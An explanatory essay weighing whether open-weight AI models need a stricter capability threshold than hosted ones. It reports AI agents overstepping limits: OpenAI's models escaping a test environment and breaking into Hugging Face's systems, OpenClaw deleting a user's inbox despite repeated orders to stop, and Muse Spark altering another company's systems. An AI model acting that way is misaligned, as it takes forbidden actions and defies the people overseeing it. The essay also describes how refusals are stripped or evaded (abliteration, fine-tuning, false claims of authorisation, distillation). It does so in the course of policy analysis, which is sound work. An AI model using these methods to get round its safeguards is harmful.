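# Arguments that open-weight AI models need no stricter capability threshold than hosted ones

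## What does it mean to say that open weights need no stricter threshold?

Companies release large AI models in two main ways. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. With a hosted model, which many writers call "closed," the company keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets people use the model through an app or a programming interface. OpenAI did both in August 2025. It published gpt-oss, its first open language model in about five years, and two days later launched GPT-5, which it offers only as a hosted model.

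As models get better at tasks such as finding flaws in software or explaining laboratory work with pathogens, developers have to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. Many people think the threshold of dangerous ability should be lower for open weights, so that a company could offer some models as a hosted service but not publish their weights. Others see no good reason for the difference. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because "the same threshold" can mean several things.

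The term "open source" adds to the confusion. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, point out that open source traditionally means publishing code, data and methods as well, which most "open" AI developers do not do. Several people quoted below use the term anyway. Misuse depends on the weights, which are what a person needs to run and alter the model.

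### Thresholds and safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards or withholds release. Most large developers have published policies that include such thresholds. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed capability thresholds first among their shared elements. These thresholds mostly concern chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or improve themselves outside human control.

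Safeguards against misuse can be built into a model or run on the developer's servers. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they can remove dangerous material from the training data. When a model runs on their servers, they can also filter what users type and what the model answers, limit the number of requests, keep logs, check identities, and have staff look for abuse and ban accounts. GPT-5 users are subject to both kinds of safeguard. Someone who downloads gpt-oss gets the refusals that OpenAI trained into it, but none of the safeguards that run on OpenAI's servers.

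### The standard case for a stricter open threshold

The case for treating open weights more strictly starts from this difference. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's refusals by training it further on new data (fine-tuning), which Özcan and colleagues say takes little money or effort. They add that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose. Licence terms don't help much. Meta forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

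The developer of an open model also cannot see what people do with it. If a gpt-oss user spends a week asking about nerve agents, OpenAI cannot tell, because the questions never reach it.

Open-weight models also can't be recalled. Özcan and colleagues write that they come with "no undo button." Hosted models can be withdrawn, as happened in the summer of 2026 after the White House flagged a security vulnerability in Anthropic's models. Anthropic disputed how serious it was, but export controls followed and forced the company to take two models, Fable and Mythos, offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. This was possible because the weights were on Anthropic's servers, and no government order could do the same to gpt-oss, which anyone can download.

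The main opponents of stricter treatment mostly accept these facts. Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who wants frontier models to be open by default, grants that an open model will be more exposed to misuse than its closed equivalent, "all else equal." So the disagreement is mainly about how much the difference matters when other things are not equal, and what a threshold is supposed to hold constant.

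### Three meanings of "the same threshold"

The first reading, equal capability, is that open-weight and hosted models should be withheld at the same level of capability. If a given score on a test of dangerous skills is enough to keep a model's weights private, it is also enough to withdraw the hosted version.

The second reading, *equal risk*, is that the same level of risk should be tolerable for open-weight and hosted models. Risk depends on what a model can do, who can use it, and what obstacles they face, so a developer who applies one standard of risk may well end up with a different capability threshold for each.

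The third reading, equal testing, is about procedure. On this reading, open and hosted models above some level of ability should go through the same tests, and whether open models get stricter treatment should depend on the results.

Developers' policies already distinguish capability from risk. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two thresholds that work in sequence. A model meets the "enabling capability threshold" if its abilities could lead to extreme harm without safeguards. Developers then use an "acceptable deployment threshold" to decide whether the model is safe enough to release with its safeguards in place. The Forum's earlier brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), gives the reason for having both: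 capability thresholds alone may not account for how people could use a system after deployment.

Some simple arithmetic shows how equal capability and equal risk come apart. Suppose that A people try to do serious harm with a model and manage to get it running. Safeguards stop a share s of their attempts. The model raises the chance that an unstopped attempt succeeds by u, the uplift, and each success causes a loss L. The expected extra harm from the release is then roughly

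A × (1 − s) × u × L

In this comparison, a model's expected harm is A × (1 − s) × uplift, where A is the number of would-be attackers, s is the share of attempts that safeguards stop, and uplift grows with capability. A developer who tolerates harm up to some fixed level withholds the model once this product exceeds that level. If A × (1 − s) is larger for an open release than for a hosted one, the open model reaches the limit at a lower capability. The two capability thresholds are the same only if A × (1 − s) is the same for both. As an example with invented numbers, if hosted safeguards stop 90% of attempts and attackers strip every safeguard from the open model, the hosted model must attract ten times as many would-be attackers for the risks to match. If hosted safeguards stop 99%, it must attract a hundred times as many.

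This formula is crude because it treats all attackers alike, although safeguards probably stop clumsy ones more often than skilled ones, and because it doesn't subtract the benefits of release. A also has to include everyone who misuses the model for as long as it is available, which for open weights is indefinitely. Still, the formula shows that anyone who thinks both risk and capability thresholds should be equal has to believe that the hosted model's larger audience, the open model's practical obstacles and the weaknesses of hosted safeguards roughly cancel out.

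Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, is an example of the equal-risk reading. If a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe such as the spread of biological weapons, Meta says it will release the model only once safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower." That bar is the same for open and hosted releases, but Meta considers different attackers for each. For a hosted release, it considers people who use the programming interface and the best known tricks for getting around refusals. For an open release, it also considers people who can train the model further.

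The difference can also affect the measured capability, before anyone considers safeguards, so the same numerical threshold can produce a stricter result for open weights. Meta's first check for cyber risk uses simple hacking puzzles, and a model that solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, with ten tries at each, counts as moderate risk or lower. For hosted releases without a fine-tuning service, Meta tests the model with suitable tools and software around it. For open releases, Meta also fine-tunes the model to see how much better it can get. A model might solve 70% of the puzzles in its strongest category as a hosted product and 80% after fine-tuning. It would pass the check for hosted release, but for open release Meta would provisionally rate it "high" and hold it back for harder tests.

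Refusal requirements widen the gap between open and hosted models. Meta's example for biological risk is that a model above the moderate level should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers apply typical attacks. A hosted model can meet such a requirement, but an open one probably could not if the attacker may retrain it until it stops refusing, unless the developer finds a safeguard that survives retraining or shows that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. Meta leaves room for considerations that favour openness, and says it may take into account the cost of misuse and the attacker's access to computing power. Even so, applying the same risk limit to both kinds of model will usually mean a lower capability ceiling for open weights.

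Equal testing doesn't settle the threshold, because someone still has to decide what follows from a test result. If the tests measure only what the model can do, and the same result has the same consequence for everyone, equal testing amounts to the same capability threshold. If the tests include an attacker who can fine-tune the open model, and the consequence depends on the remaining risk, it amounts to the same risk threshold. People can therefore agree on mandatory testing and put off the dispute about thresholds until the first worrying result.

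### Where the advocates stand

A 2026 post from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, comes closest to making the claim about models of equal capability. It rejects the idea that open models pose a greater risk than "equally powerful closed models." If that is right, there is no reason to withhold an open model at a lower level of capability than a closed one. But the post offers little support for this premise. It is mostly about cost, flexibility and competition, which are good reasons to want open models but don't bear on whether they are riskier. It does not discuss fine-tuning, monitoring or recall, and it allows that the security of a closed model is sometimes preferable. The only security incident it mentions is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, which it wrongly attributes to Anthropic's Claude instead of OpenAI's models.

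Brooks (2025) makes a more careful argument, which concerns the burden of proof, in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers. He noticed that OpenAI and Meta were both starting to keep their open models behind the frontier and their closed models at it. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the company's best closed models. Brooks thinks uncertainty about risk is a poor justification for a permanent gap. He argues that developers should be allowed to publish powerful models by default, and that governments should step in only when a model poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. He thinks any restriction needs evidence that meets "a minimum threshold of confidence."

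One of his reasons is that a model's safeguards are never the only defence against harm. Banks block suspicious payments, security firms fix vulnerabilities, and suppliers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can check their customers. Another is that if the best models are always closed, users who need to inspect or adapt one will depend on a few large firms. Many developers already adapt open models. By August 2025 they had shared over 140,000 models derived from Meta's Llama and 160,000 derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Brooks adds that vague liability rules are a greater burden on open developers, who cannot control what others do with their work.

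Of the three readings, Brooks is nearer to equal risk than to equal capability, with a strong presumption in favour of release. He is also fairly close to equal testing, since he would accept a duty to get third-party evaluations before releasing a frontier model. His argument is weak on timing. A company that waits for confident evidence about a hosted model can still act when the evidence arrives, but evidence that arrives after an open model's release is too late, as Brooks concedes when he writes that such models may be impossible to withdraw. He also defines risk, roughly, so that low confidence makes a risk smaller. This is a mistake because an uncertain estimate may be too low as easily as too high.

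Brooks's claim that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages" also described the models of August 2025. Less than a year later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and used a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's systems. Brooks's evidence therefore needs an update before it can be as convincing as it was, although the incident doesn't show whether open models are riskier.

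The industry took up the question in July 2026, when US officials were considering how to respond to Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, began with 25 signatories (Fortune, 2026). By 2 August it had 235, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models." They argue that open weights spread the benefits of AI, give customers control and let more people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that closed models can also fail or be compromised by attackers.

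The signatories also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks," because the developer loses control after release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. That concession covers much of the standard case for a stricter threshold. But they reject prohibition as the remedy, along with the assumption that closed systems are safer by default, and they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms." None of this commits them to a capability threshold, so their signatures shouldn't be read as support for holding open and hosted models to the same one. Meta signed the letter, and its own framework has the company test open releases against stronger attackers. OpenAI signed it too, a year after publishing an open model that it had deliberately kept less capable than its frontier models.

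Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a post Anthropic published on 27 July. He denied that the company had ever called for a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good." He proposed mandatory safety testing for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed," with weaker models exempt. Whether open models pose an increased risk, he wrote, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance."

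Amodei says that open-weight models "potentially" present a higher risk because guardrails are hard to apply, use is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw the weights. He also disputes the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders, and fears that attackers will have the advantage in biology. His position is therefore compatible with a stricter threshold for open weights, but also with the same threshold for open and hosted models if someone finds a safeguard that lasts. He mentions research by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio on training methods that might help. He doesn't say which test results should lead to which restrictions, so he leaves the threshold unsettled.

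Özcan and colleagues go further than any of these four. They want developers to demonstrate that a model is safe before releasing its weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* sets out the same proposal, in which the conditions for release become stricter as models advance and some weights might in the future be available only to verified users. Brooks would instead require evidence of danger before restricting release, so the two approaches lead to opposite decisions when the evidence is thin, as it often is at the frontier.

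### Who benefits

Most of the parties have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) says that how a company makes money "can help predict its position." Nvidia sells chips, and demand for them grows as people run more models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they can serve, and both were preparing to go public when the letter came out. Capable open models threaten the prices they can charge. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, says he believes many of the labs' safety views are "very genuinely held" but calls the companies vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Brooks used to lead public policy at Stability AI, which became known for an open image model. Cato sells no models but has long favored less regulation.

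These interests are a reason to check each argument, but they don't show whether any of them is right. Companies' positions also don't always match their interests. Google and OpenAI signed the letter although they mostly sell hosted models, and Amodei opposes a ban on Chinese open models even though he says it would protect American AI companies from competition. However, signing was easy for a company like OpenAI because the letter doesn't call for it to do anything.

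Some arguments about open models prove less than they seem to. When Nvidia launched an alliance in support of open models, three days after the letter, the company wrote that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems." That is true and not seriously disputed, but a threshold depends on the size of the risk, which may still differ between open and hosted models.

### The claims that need testing

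Removable safeguards, unmonitored use and permanent copies all push towards a lower capability threshold for open weights. Anyone who wants the thresholds to be equal needs something that pushes back about as hard. It also has to push back at the level of capability where a developer would actually consider withholding a model, since nobody proposes to withhold weak ones. The candidates are these:

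- Hosted products reach far more people than open models do, so the misuse that gets past their safeguards may add up to as much harm.
- Hosted safeguards fail often enough that an attacker gains little by switching to an open model.
- Running a large open model takes computing power and skill that most attackers lack.
- Comparable weights are often public already, in which case one more release adds little marginal risk, the risk beyond what existing models and tools already create.
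- Open weights help defenders at least as much as attackers. The evidence for this comes mainly from computer security, and it may not carry over to biological weapons.
- Safety researchers need the weights of the most capable models to find problems that nobody can find through a hosted service.
- Gradual open release gives society time to adapt to each new level of capability before the next one arrives.

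## Does a larger audience make a hosted model as dangerous as an open one?

The argument from reach starts with how many people use hosted products. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and more than 1.2 billion by late 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Google says a billion people a month use its Gemini app, and in autumn 2025 Meta claimed that its assistant had over a billion monthly users. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out that these monthly figures are not directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly ones.

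Nobody can count the users of open-weight models in the same way, because people run copies on their own machines. The more useful figures for misuse count models that someone has altered to stop refusing requests. A popular method is "abliteration," which changes the model's weights. Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 in May 2026, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). A few months later, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* put the number above 8,000. The law firm Akerman reports that, according to the creator of Heretic, a free program that automates the process, people have used it to make over 3,500 models with 13 million downloads between them.

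Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. One person may download dozens of models, and a single copy on a server can serve thousands of people. Many people who use open-weight models never download them, because they pay a third-party host to run them.

Still, the figures support a strong version of the argument. Even on the generous assumption that each of the 13 million downloads came from a different person, ChatGPT's weekly audience is about 90 times larger. If would-be attackers were equally common in both groups, a hosted model whose safeguards stopped 98% of attempts would let through nearly twice as much misuse as the stripped models. On this view, a developer that worries about open weights should worry more about serving a hosted model to a billion people.

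This argument is weak because it assumes that would-be attackers are equally common in both groups. People who download a model because it never refuses are looking for answers that other models withhold. Most of them probably have lawful reasons, such as security testing or irritation at needless refusals, but they are far from a random sample of the public. If, to use invented rates, one ChatGPT user in a million and one downloader of a stripped model in 10,000 wanted to do serious harm, there would be 1,200 such people on ChatGPT and 1,300 with stripped models, even though ChatGPT's audience is 90 times larger.

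### A simple model of misuse

The formula from the previous section needs one more term, T, for how long access lasts:

A × (1 − s) × u × L × T

A now counts only the people seeking serious harm at any one time. Two equally capable models give the same uplift, u, and lead to the same damage, L, so those terms cancel in the comparison. The difference then depends on the number of people, the share who get usable help, and the time.

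All the numbers in the following example are invented.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| People seeking serious harm who can use it | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share who get usable help | 2% | 100% |
| People helped | 20 | 100 |
| Months of access | 1 | 12 |
| People helped × months | 20 | 1,200 |

The open model helps five times as many attackers as the hosted model, even though the hosted model has ten times as many would-be attackers. For the two models to help the same number, 10% of attempts on the hosted model would have to succeed.

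The difference is larger when we count how long the help lasts. Suppose the hosted developer finds and fixes the gap in its safeguards within a month, while the open weights stay useful for a year, until better models or better defences make them obsolete. The ratio is then 60 to 1. Even if the safeguards failed for all 1,000 people on the hosted model during that month, the total would be 1,000 person-months of help, against 1,200 from the open weights.

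A defender of equal thresholds should challenge the one-month figure. Attackers who lose one way around the safeguards can look for another, and if they always find one within days, their access to the hosted model is effectively continuous. T is then the same for both models, and the ratio falls back to five. Open weights can also lose their value in less than a year if a stronger open model replaces them. So 60 is near the highest ratio the example supports.

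The assumption that the open model helps everyone who runs it looks about right as far as refusals go. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that Tech Against Terrorism, which built a benchmark to measure how readily models assist terrorists, found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on abliterated models in its pilot. But a model stripped of its refusals and shrunk to fit modest hardware may give worse answers than the original. If it gave half the uplift, the 100 people in the example would count as 50, which is still more than 20.

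The figure of 100 people able to run the model may be too low, because attackers could use a copy that someone else runs. A startup called Abliteration.ai sells access to a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with its refusal training removed. It markets the service to security testers, but journalists reportedly found it easy to misuse, according to Renascence's *Open-weight AI models now sold with safety filters stripped*. If services like this reached half of the 1,000 people in the example, 50% of attempts on the original hosted model would have to succeed for it to be as dangerous as the open one. Such a host could keep logs, and the authorities could shut it down, which would restore some of the control lost by publishing the weights, though the developer has no say in whether the host uses that control.

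### Counting the benefits

A larger audience also increases a model's benefits, and anyone who cites audience size to show how much harm a hosted model does should count those benefits too. A hosted model with a billion users helps a great many people with their work and studies, so a developer might reasonably accept more total misuse from it than from an open model that few people use.

If a model is already available as a hosted service, only the benefits that require open weights can justify the extra misuse from publishing them, and therefore an equal threshold. A student who wants help with an essay, for example, gains little from the weights. The benefits that do require them include keeping confidential data off other companies' servers, changing the model itself, and owning a tool that no provider can take away. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes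 that last benefit as the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs."

Hosted models could partly match some benefits of open weights. Open-weight models tend to be cheaper, but a hosted provider could cut its prices. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for its investigation because the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus blocked the work. Open weights had an advantage at the time, but a provider could have offered much the same help by giving vetted investigators a hosted model with fewer restrictions.

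### Attackers can choose where to go

Anyone a hosted model refuses can try an open one, so in practice the 1,000 people on the hosted model and the 100 with the open one overlap, although the example so far treats them as separate groups. Suppose all 1,000 start with the hosted model and 20 get help. If one in ten of the other 980 can run the open model, publishing the weights helps 98 more people, for a total of 118.

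This undermines the argument from reach, which compares the total misuse of two products. A developer deciding whether to publish weights needs to know how much misuse publication would add. ChatGPT's large audience doesn't reduce that amount. If anything, it means more people will be refused and look for an alternative.

Some attackers do switch to open models when hosted ones refuse. *BOSSAI*, by the security company Acronis, describes an operator in Taiwan who built a network of 12 AI agents and aimed it at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Commercial models helped him build the infrastructure, but they refused every request to find or exploit a vulnerability, and some asked him to prove that the work was legal. Chinese open-weight models in their original form refused too. He then turned to abliterated models, which have had their refusal behaviour removed, and ran them on his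 own hardware. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, including thefts of medical and personal data.

The local models he switched to were less effective and short of computing power, and the agents made frequent mistakes. They passed over a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their assignment. The open models therefore gave him less uplift than he had wanted from the hosted ones, so the two terms that cancel in the formula did not cancel in his case.

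Talos, the threat research group at the networking company Cisco, saw another attacker abandon a censored model for an uncensored version, which did the task without question. Talos also found that attackers often didn't need to switch. Most of the time they told the model they had permission, and it complied.

Xanthorox, a hacking service on underground markets, advertised itself as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. But Google found that it relied on jailbroken commercial models, including Google's own Gemini. Its operators could have charged for privacy, but they evidently found it easier or better to resell someone else's hosted model.

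The cases of 2026 are good evidence that attackers value quality and convenience, and that hosted safeguards often fail to keep them out. They are weaker evidence about equal thresholds, because the dispute is about open and hosted models of the same capability, and the hosted models in these cases were usually stronger than the open ones the attackers could run. If the models were equally good, attackers would have fewer reasons to put up with refusals and bans, and more of them would probably switch to open models than these cases suggest.

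### Documented misuse of hosted and open models

Most of the well-documented cases involve hosted models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used Claude for a largely autonomous espionage campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that attackers of every kind have since adopted the same way of working. One group in the report, whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage, used AI at every stage of its operations against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, its AI agents rewrote the code until it was no longer detected.

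Other attackers in the report were criminals. Suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole API keys, which let software use a hosted model on the key owner's account, and used one key for about three weeks to attack further targets. That is close to the one month of access in the invented example, though one case is weak evidence of what is typical.

The same report includes five case studies of researchers who used Claude for advanced biology work that could also help someone develop biological weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Some of them got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. In one case, from May, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Such research can lead to vaccines or to a more dangerous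 virus. Anthropic banned the accounts but was unsure what the researchers intended, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. These cases show that people can get past access controls, but not that anyone used Claude to build a weapon.

The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of how many attackers a hosted product has. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025 and, in its next update, 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The company bans accounts for breaking any of its policies, including the rules on which countries it serves. Some bans are also mistakes, and it reversed 42,000 of them on appeal. Very few of the 11.4 million accounts are likely to belong to people attempting the kind of catastrophe that capability thresholds are about.

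The best-known attack that people attribute to open models hit Taiwan's government in July 2026. The Israeli security company Dream disclosed it in August. The attackers ran up to eight AI agents at a time for four days, got into at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that overseas hackers had combined manual work with AI agents.

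Dream's researchers could not tell which model the attackers used, according to Tom's Hardware, so it is unknown whether its weights were open. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* says the attackers used "open-source artificial intelligence models," but the tools it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent frameworks, which are programs that let a language model carry out tasks in many steps. These frameworks can work with either an open or a hosted model.

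The attackers got past the model's safeguards by describing the break-in as an authorised security test. They would hardly have needed that excuse with an abliterated model, which has had its refusals removed, so they were probably using either a hosted model or an open one with its refusals intact. Since we can't tell which, the case shouldn't count as evidence for either side.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uncovered a campaign that is harder to classify. A Chinese-speaking attacker tried several models and chose DeepSeek to run his autonomous attacks. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but he used the company's hosted service, so he needed no hardware to run the model and DeepSeek could in principle have cut him off. OpenAI's safeguards blocked his requests, and the company disabled an account it believes was his. The autonomous attacks failed, and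 the break-ins that Unit 42 confirmed, including data thefts from three organisations, came from his manual work.

Unit 42 concludes that he probably chose DeepSeek because it was the most permissive. He is therefore another example of an attacker who compared models before choosing one. But his choice also means that hosted models don't always have strong safeguards, so the case for treating them more leniently applies only to providers that monitor use and enforce their rules.

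### Why hosted misuse is easier to see

Misuse of hosted models is easier to document, which may partly explain why they look like the bigger problem in published cases. A provider has records of what people ask and what the model answers, and can search them for abuse, while the developer of an open model has no such records. Anthropic could describe the Russian-speaking group's methods in detail because the group had done so much of its work through Claude. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws partly on data from Gemini.

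Investigators who lack such records often depend on attackers' mistakes. Unit 42 found its attacker because one of his agents, following a command, started a file server that exposed everything in his home directory to the internet. Dream came across a 160-megabyte archive online. A more careful attacker running a model on his own hardware might leave no evidence that he had used AI.

Researchers can also scan the internet for open models that people have left exposed. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys did this for 293 days, looking at models run with a popular tool called Ollama, according to Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026). They could read the system prompt, the standing instructions for how a model should behave, in about a quarter of cases, and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harm. They also found hundreds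 of models whose guardrails someone had removed. The scan could not detect models that weren't exposed to the internet, and a cautious attacker would keep a model unexposed.

In another invented example, providers detect half of all serious misuse on their services, and outsiders detect 2% of the misuse of open models. Twenty published hosted cases and two open ones would then imply 40 actual hosted cases and 100 actual open ones. Nobody knows the true detection rates, so the hidden misuse of open models may be large or small, and the published record can't show that hosted models cause more harm.

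### Does logging deter attackers?

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that logging may also prevent misuse by making attackers reluctant to use hosted models at all. An attacker on a hosted service has to keep replacing banned accounts and find prompts that get past the refusals. Even if he manages both, the provider keeps a record, and if it discovers him later, defenders learn his methods, goals and targets. Saxe compares this to hiding in a panopticon, a prison in which the guards can watch every inmate, and thinks the risk of exposure helped limit attackers' use of AI agents.

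In his view GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, removed that risk. He considers it the first open-weight model widely regarded as able to carry out long tasks on its own, and says that an attacker could train away its refusals and run it privately on eight high-end chips. He expects a black market to follow, in which criminals sell access to such models much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. If he is right, the formula understates the advantage of hosting, because it includes the attempts that safeguards stop but leaves out those that people never make for fear of the logs.

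Saxe offers little evidence that the risk of exposure deters attackers, saying only that it "seems to have been costly enough." Anthropic's September report shows that spies and criminals used Claude extensively despite that risk. They also suffered the exposure he describes, since Anthropic published details of their tools and targets and shared intelligence with the authorities. But attackers who stayed away because of the logs would not appear in any report, so it is hard to say how many there were.

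Unit 42's account of one attacker gives the idea some support. He sent his traffic to Claude and OpenAI's Codex through a proxy to make it harder to trace, and he changed Codex's settings to limit what it stored. But he connected directly to DeepSeek, which could also have logged his requests. Perhaps he feared logging only by companies that he expected to act on it or to cooperate with his targets' governments.

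Saxe thinks it is too late to withhold open weights, and wants defenders to get the strongest hosted models quickly, even if some attackers get them too. He objects that the authorities restricted Mythos, which was constantly monitored, while anyone could download GLM-5.2. But the same reasoning implies different thresholds for open and hosted models. If monitoring makes a hosted model safer than an equally capable open one, a developer can offer the hosted model at a level of capability where publishing the weights would be unwise.

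Z.ai temporarily distinguished between controlled access and open release. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and delayed the public release by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It acknowledged that once the weights were public, it would have no control over how people used or changed the model.

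### Where reach does matter

The argument from reach works much better for harms to ordinary users. WXXI News notes that some parents have accused chatbots of encouraging their children to hurt themselves. People may also rely on a chatbot's medical or financial advice when they shouldn't. These users aren't trying to get around a safeguard, and hardly any would switch to an open model if the hosted one behaved differently. The number of people at risk grows with the audience. A fault that harms one user in a million each week would harm about 1,200 people a week on ChatGPT, and 13 on a product with 13 million users.

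Audience size matters somewhat for impulsive misuse. People have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence despite the guardrails, and someone acting on impulse may use whatever app is already on his phone. But making a pathogen more dangerous takes months of work, which leaves plenty of time to find a model with weaker guardrails. Capability thresholds mostly concern long projects like this, for which audience size matters least.

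The exception is AI systems that act outside human control, which many developers' policies also cover. An agent can cause damage without anyone intending it. OpenClaw, for example, deleted the inbox of Meta's director of AI alignment while she repeatedly told it to stop. Such accidents will increase as more people run capable agents, so a developer has good reason to test a widely used hosted agent at least as strictly as an open one. Unlike the developer of an open agent, though, the hosted developer can correct or suspend the agent for all its users at once.

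## How much protection do hosted safeguards add?

The comparison so far has assumed that hosted safeguards stop most attempts at misuse. Opponents of a stricter threshold for open weights can dispute this with the parity argument. Hosted safeguards fail too, rivals can copy a closed model by training on its answers, and thieves can steal its weights. If these problems are bad enough, keeping a model on the developer's servers adds too little safety to justify a different threshold.

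In a Tech Policy Press article, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) makes the core claim that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too. They can do this by fine-tuning the model or by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. MacCarthy objects that a new US government safety review, voluntary in name, apparently leaves out open-weight models. His claim answers one defence of that omission, which is that guardrails on an open model are pointless because attackers can sometimes strip them within minutes.

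MacCarthy thinks the chance that someone will remove safeguards is "simply not a good reason for failing to put them in place," so the government should review open and closed models alike. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a hosted model, altered another company's systems during a security test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. It would be odd to test the newer version less thoroughly just because its weights are due to be published. This argument supports equal testing, and MacCarthy would ban open models that fail. To support an equal capability threshold, he would also have to show that safeguards can be removed from closed models about as easily as from open ones, and he doesn't argue that they can.

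### Copying and theft

Fine-tuning is the easiest route around safeguards for a hosted developer to block. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that researchers have used such services to undo safety training. But the developer decides whether to offer the service, can inspect the data that customers upload, and can exclude its most dangerous models.

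Distillation is harder to prevent. It is also more work for the copier, who has to collect many answers from the original model without getting banned and then pay to train a model on them. The copy need not have the original's safeguards. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that such copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original." A day later, Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer consistently true, citing the hacking skills of GLM-5.1, an earlier model in Z.ai's GLM series.

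If Lebovic is right, hosting a model still delays public access to its abilities, but only until someone finishes a copy, which won't take long. Refusals also protect some of the most specific dangerous knowledge, because the copier can learn only from answers that the hosted model gives. They protect hacking skills less well, since a model that learns to program from harmless answers has learned much of what hacking requires.

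MacCarthy doesn't discuss theft, which would be worse for a hosted developer than copying because a thief with the weights can do anything a downloader can. But a spy agency that stole them would probably keep them to itself, which leaves far fewer potential attackers than publication does. A theft followed by a public leak would be equivalent to an open release. If a developer puts the chance of that at 10% over the model's useful life, hosting still has a 90% chance of avoiding it, and a leak would have to be nearly certain before theft made the two forms of release equally risky.

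Citing theft and copying to defend open release also has a problem. If hosting protects so little, a developer could make the thresholds equal by withholding hosted models sooner. The parity argument requires only that the two thresholds be close together, so a cautious reader could accept it and conclude that companies are too relaxed about hosted models.

### Which safeguards survive release

Publishing the weights affects each safeguard differently.

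| Safeguard | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Users can get around them but can't delete them | Anyone with the skill can delete them |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer applies them to all users | Whoever runs the model can switch them off |
| Monitoring and bans | The developer can see and stop abuse | The developer sees nothing and can ban nobody |
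| Later repair | Reaches every user | Reaches only people who choose the new version |
| Withdrawal | Ends access | Existing copies keep working |
| Missing dangerous knowledge | Stays missing | Stays missing until someone trains it back in |

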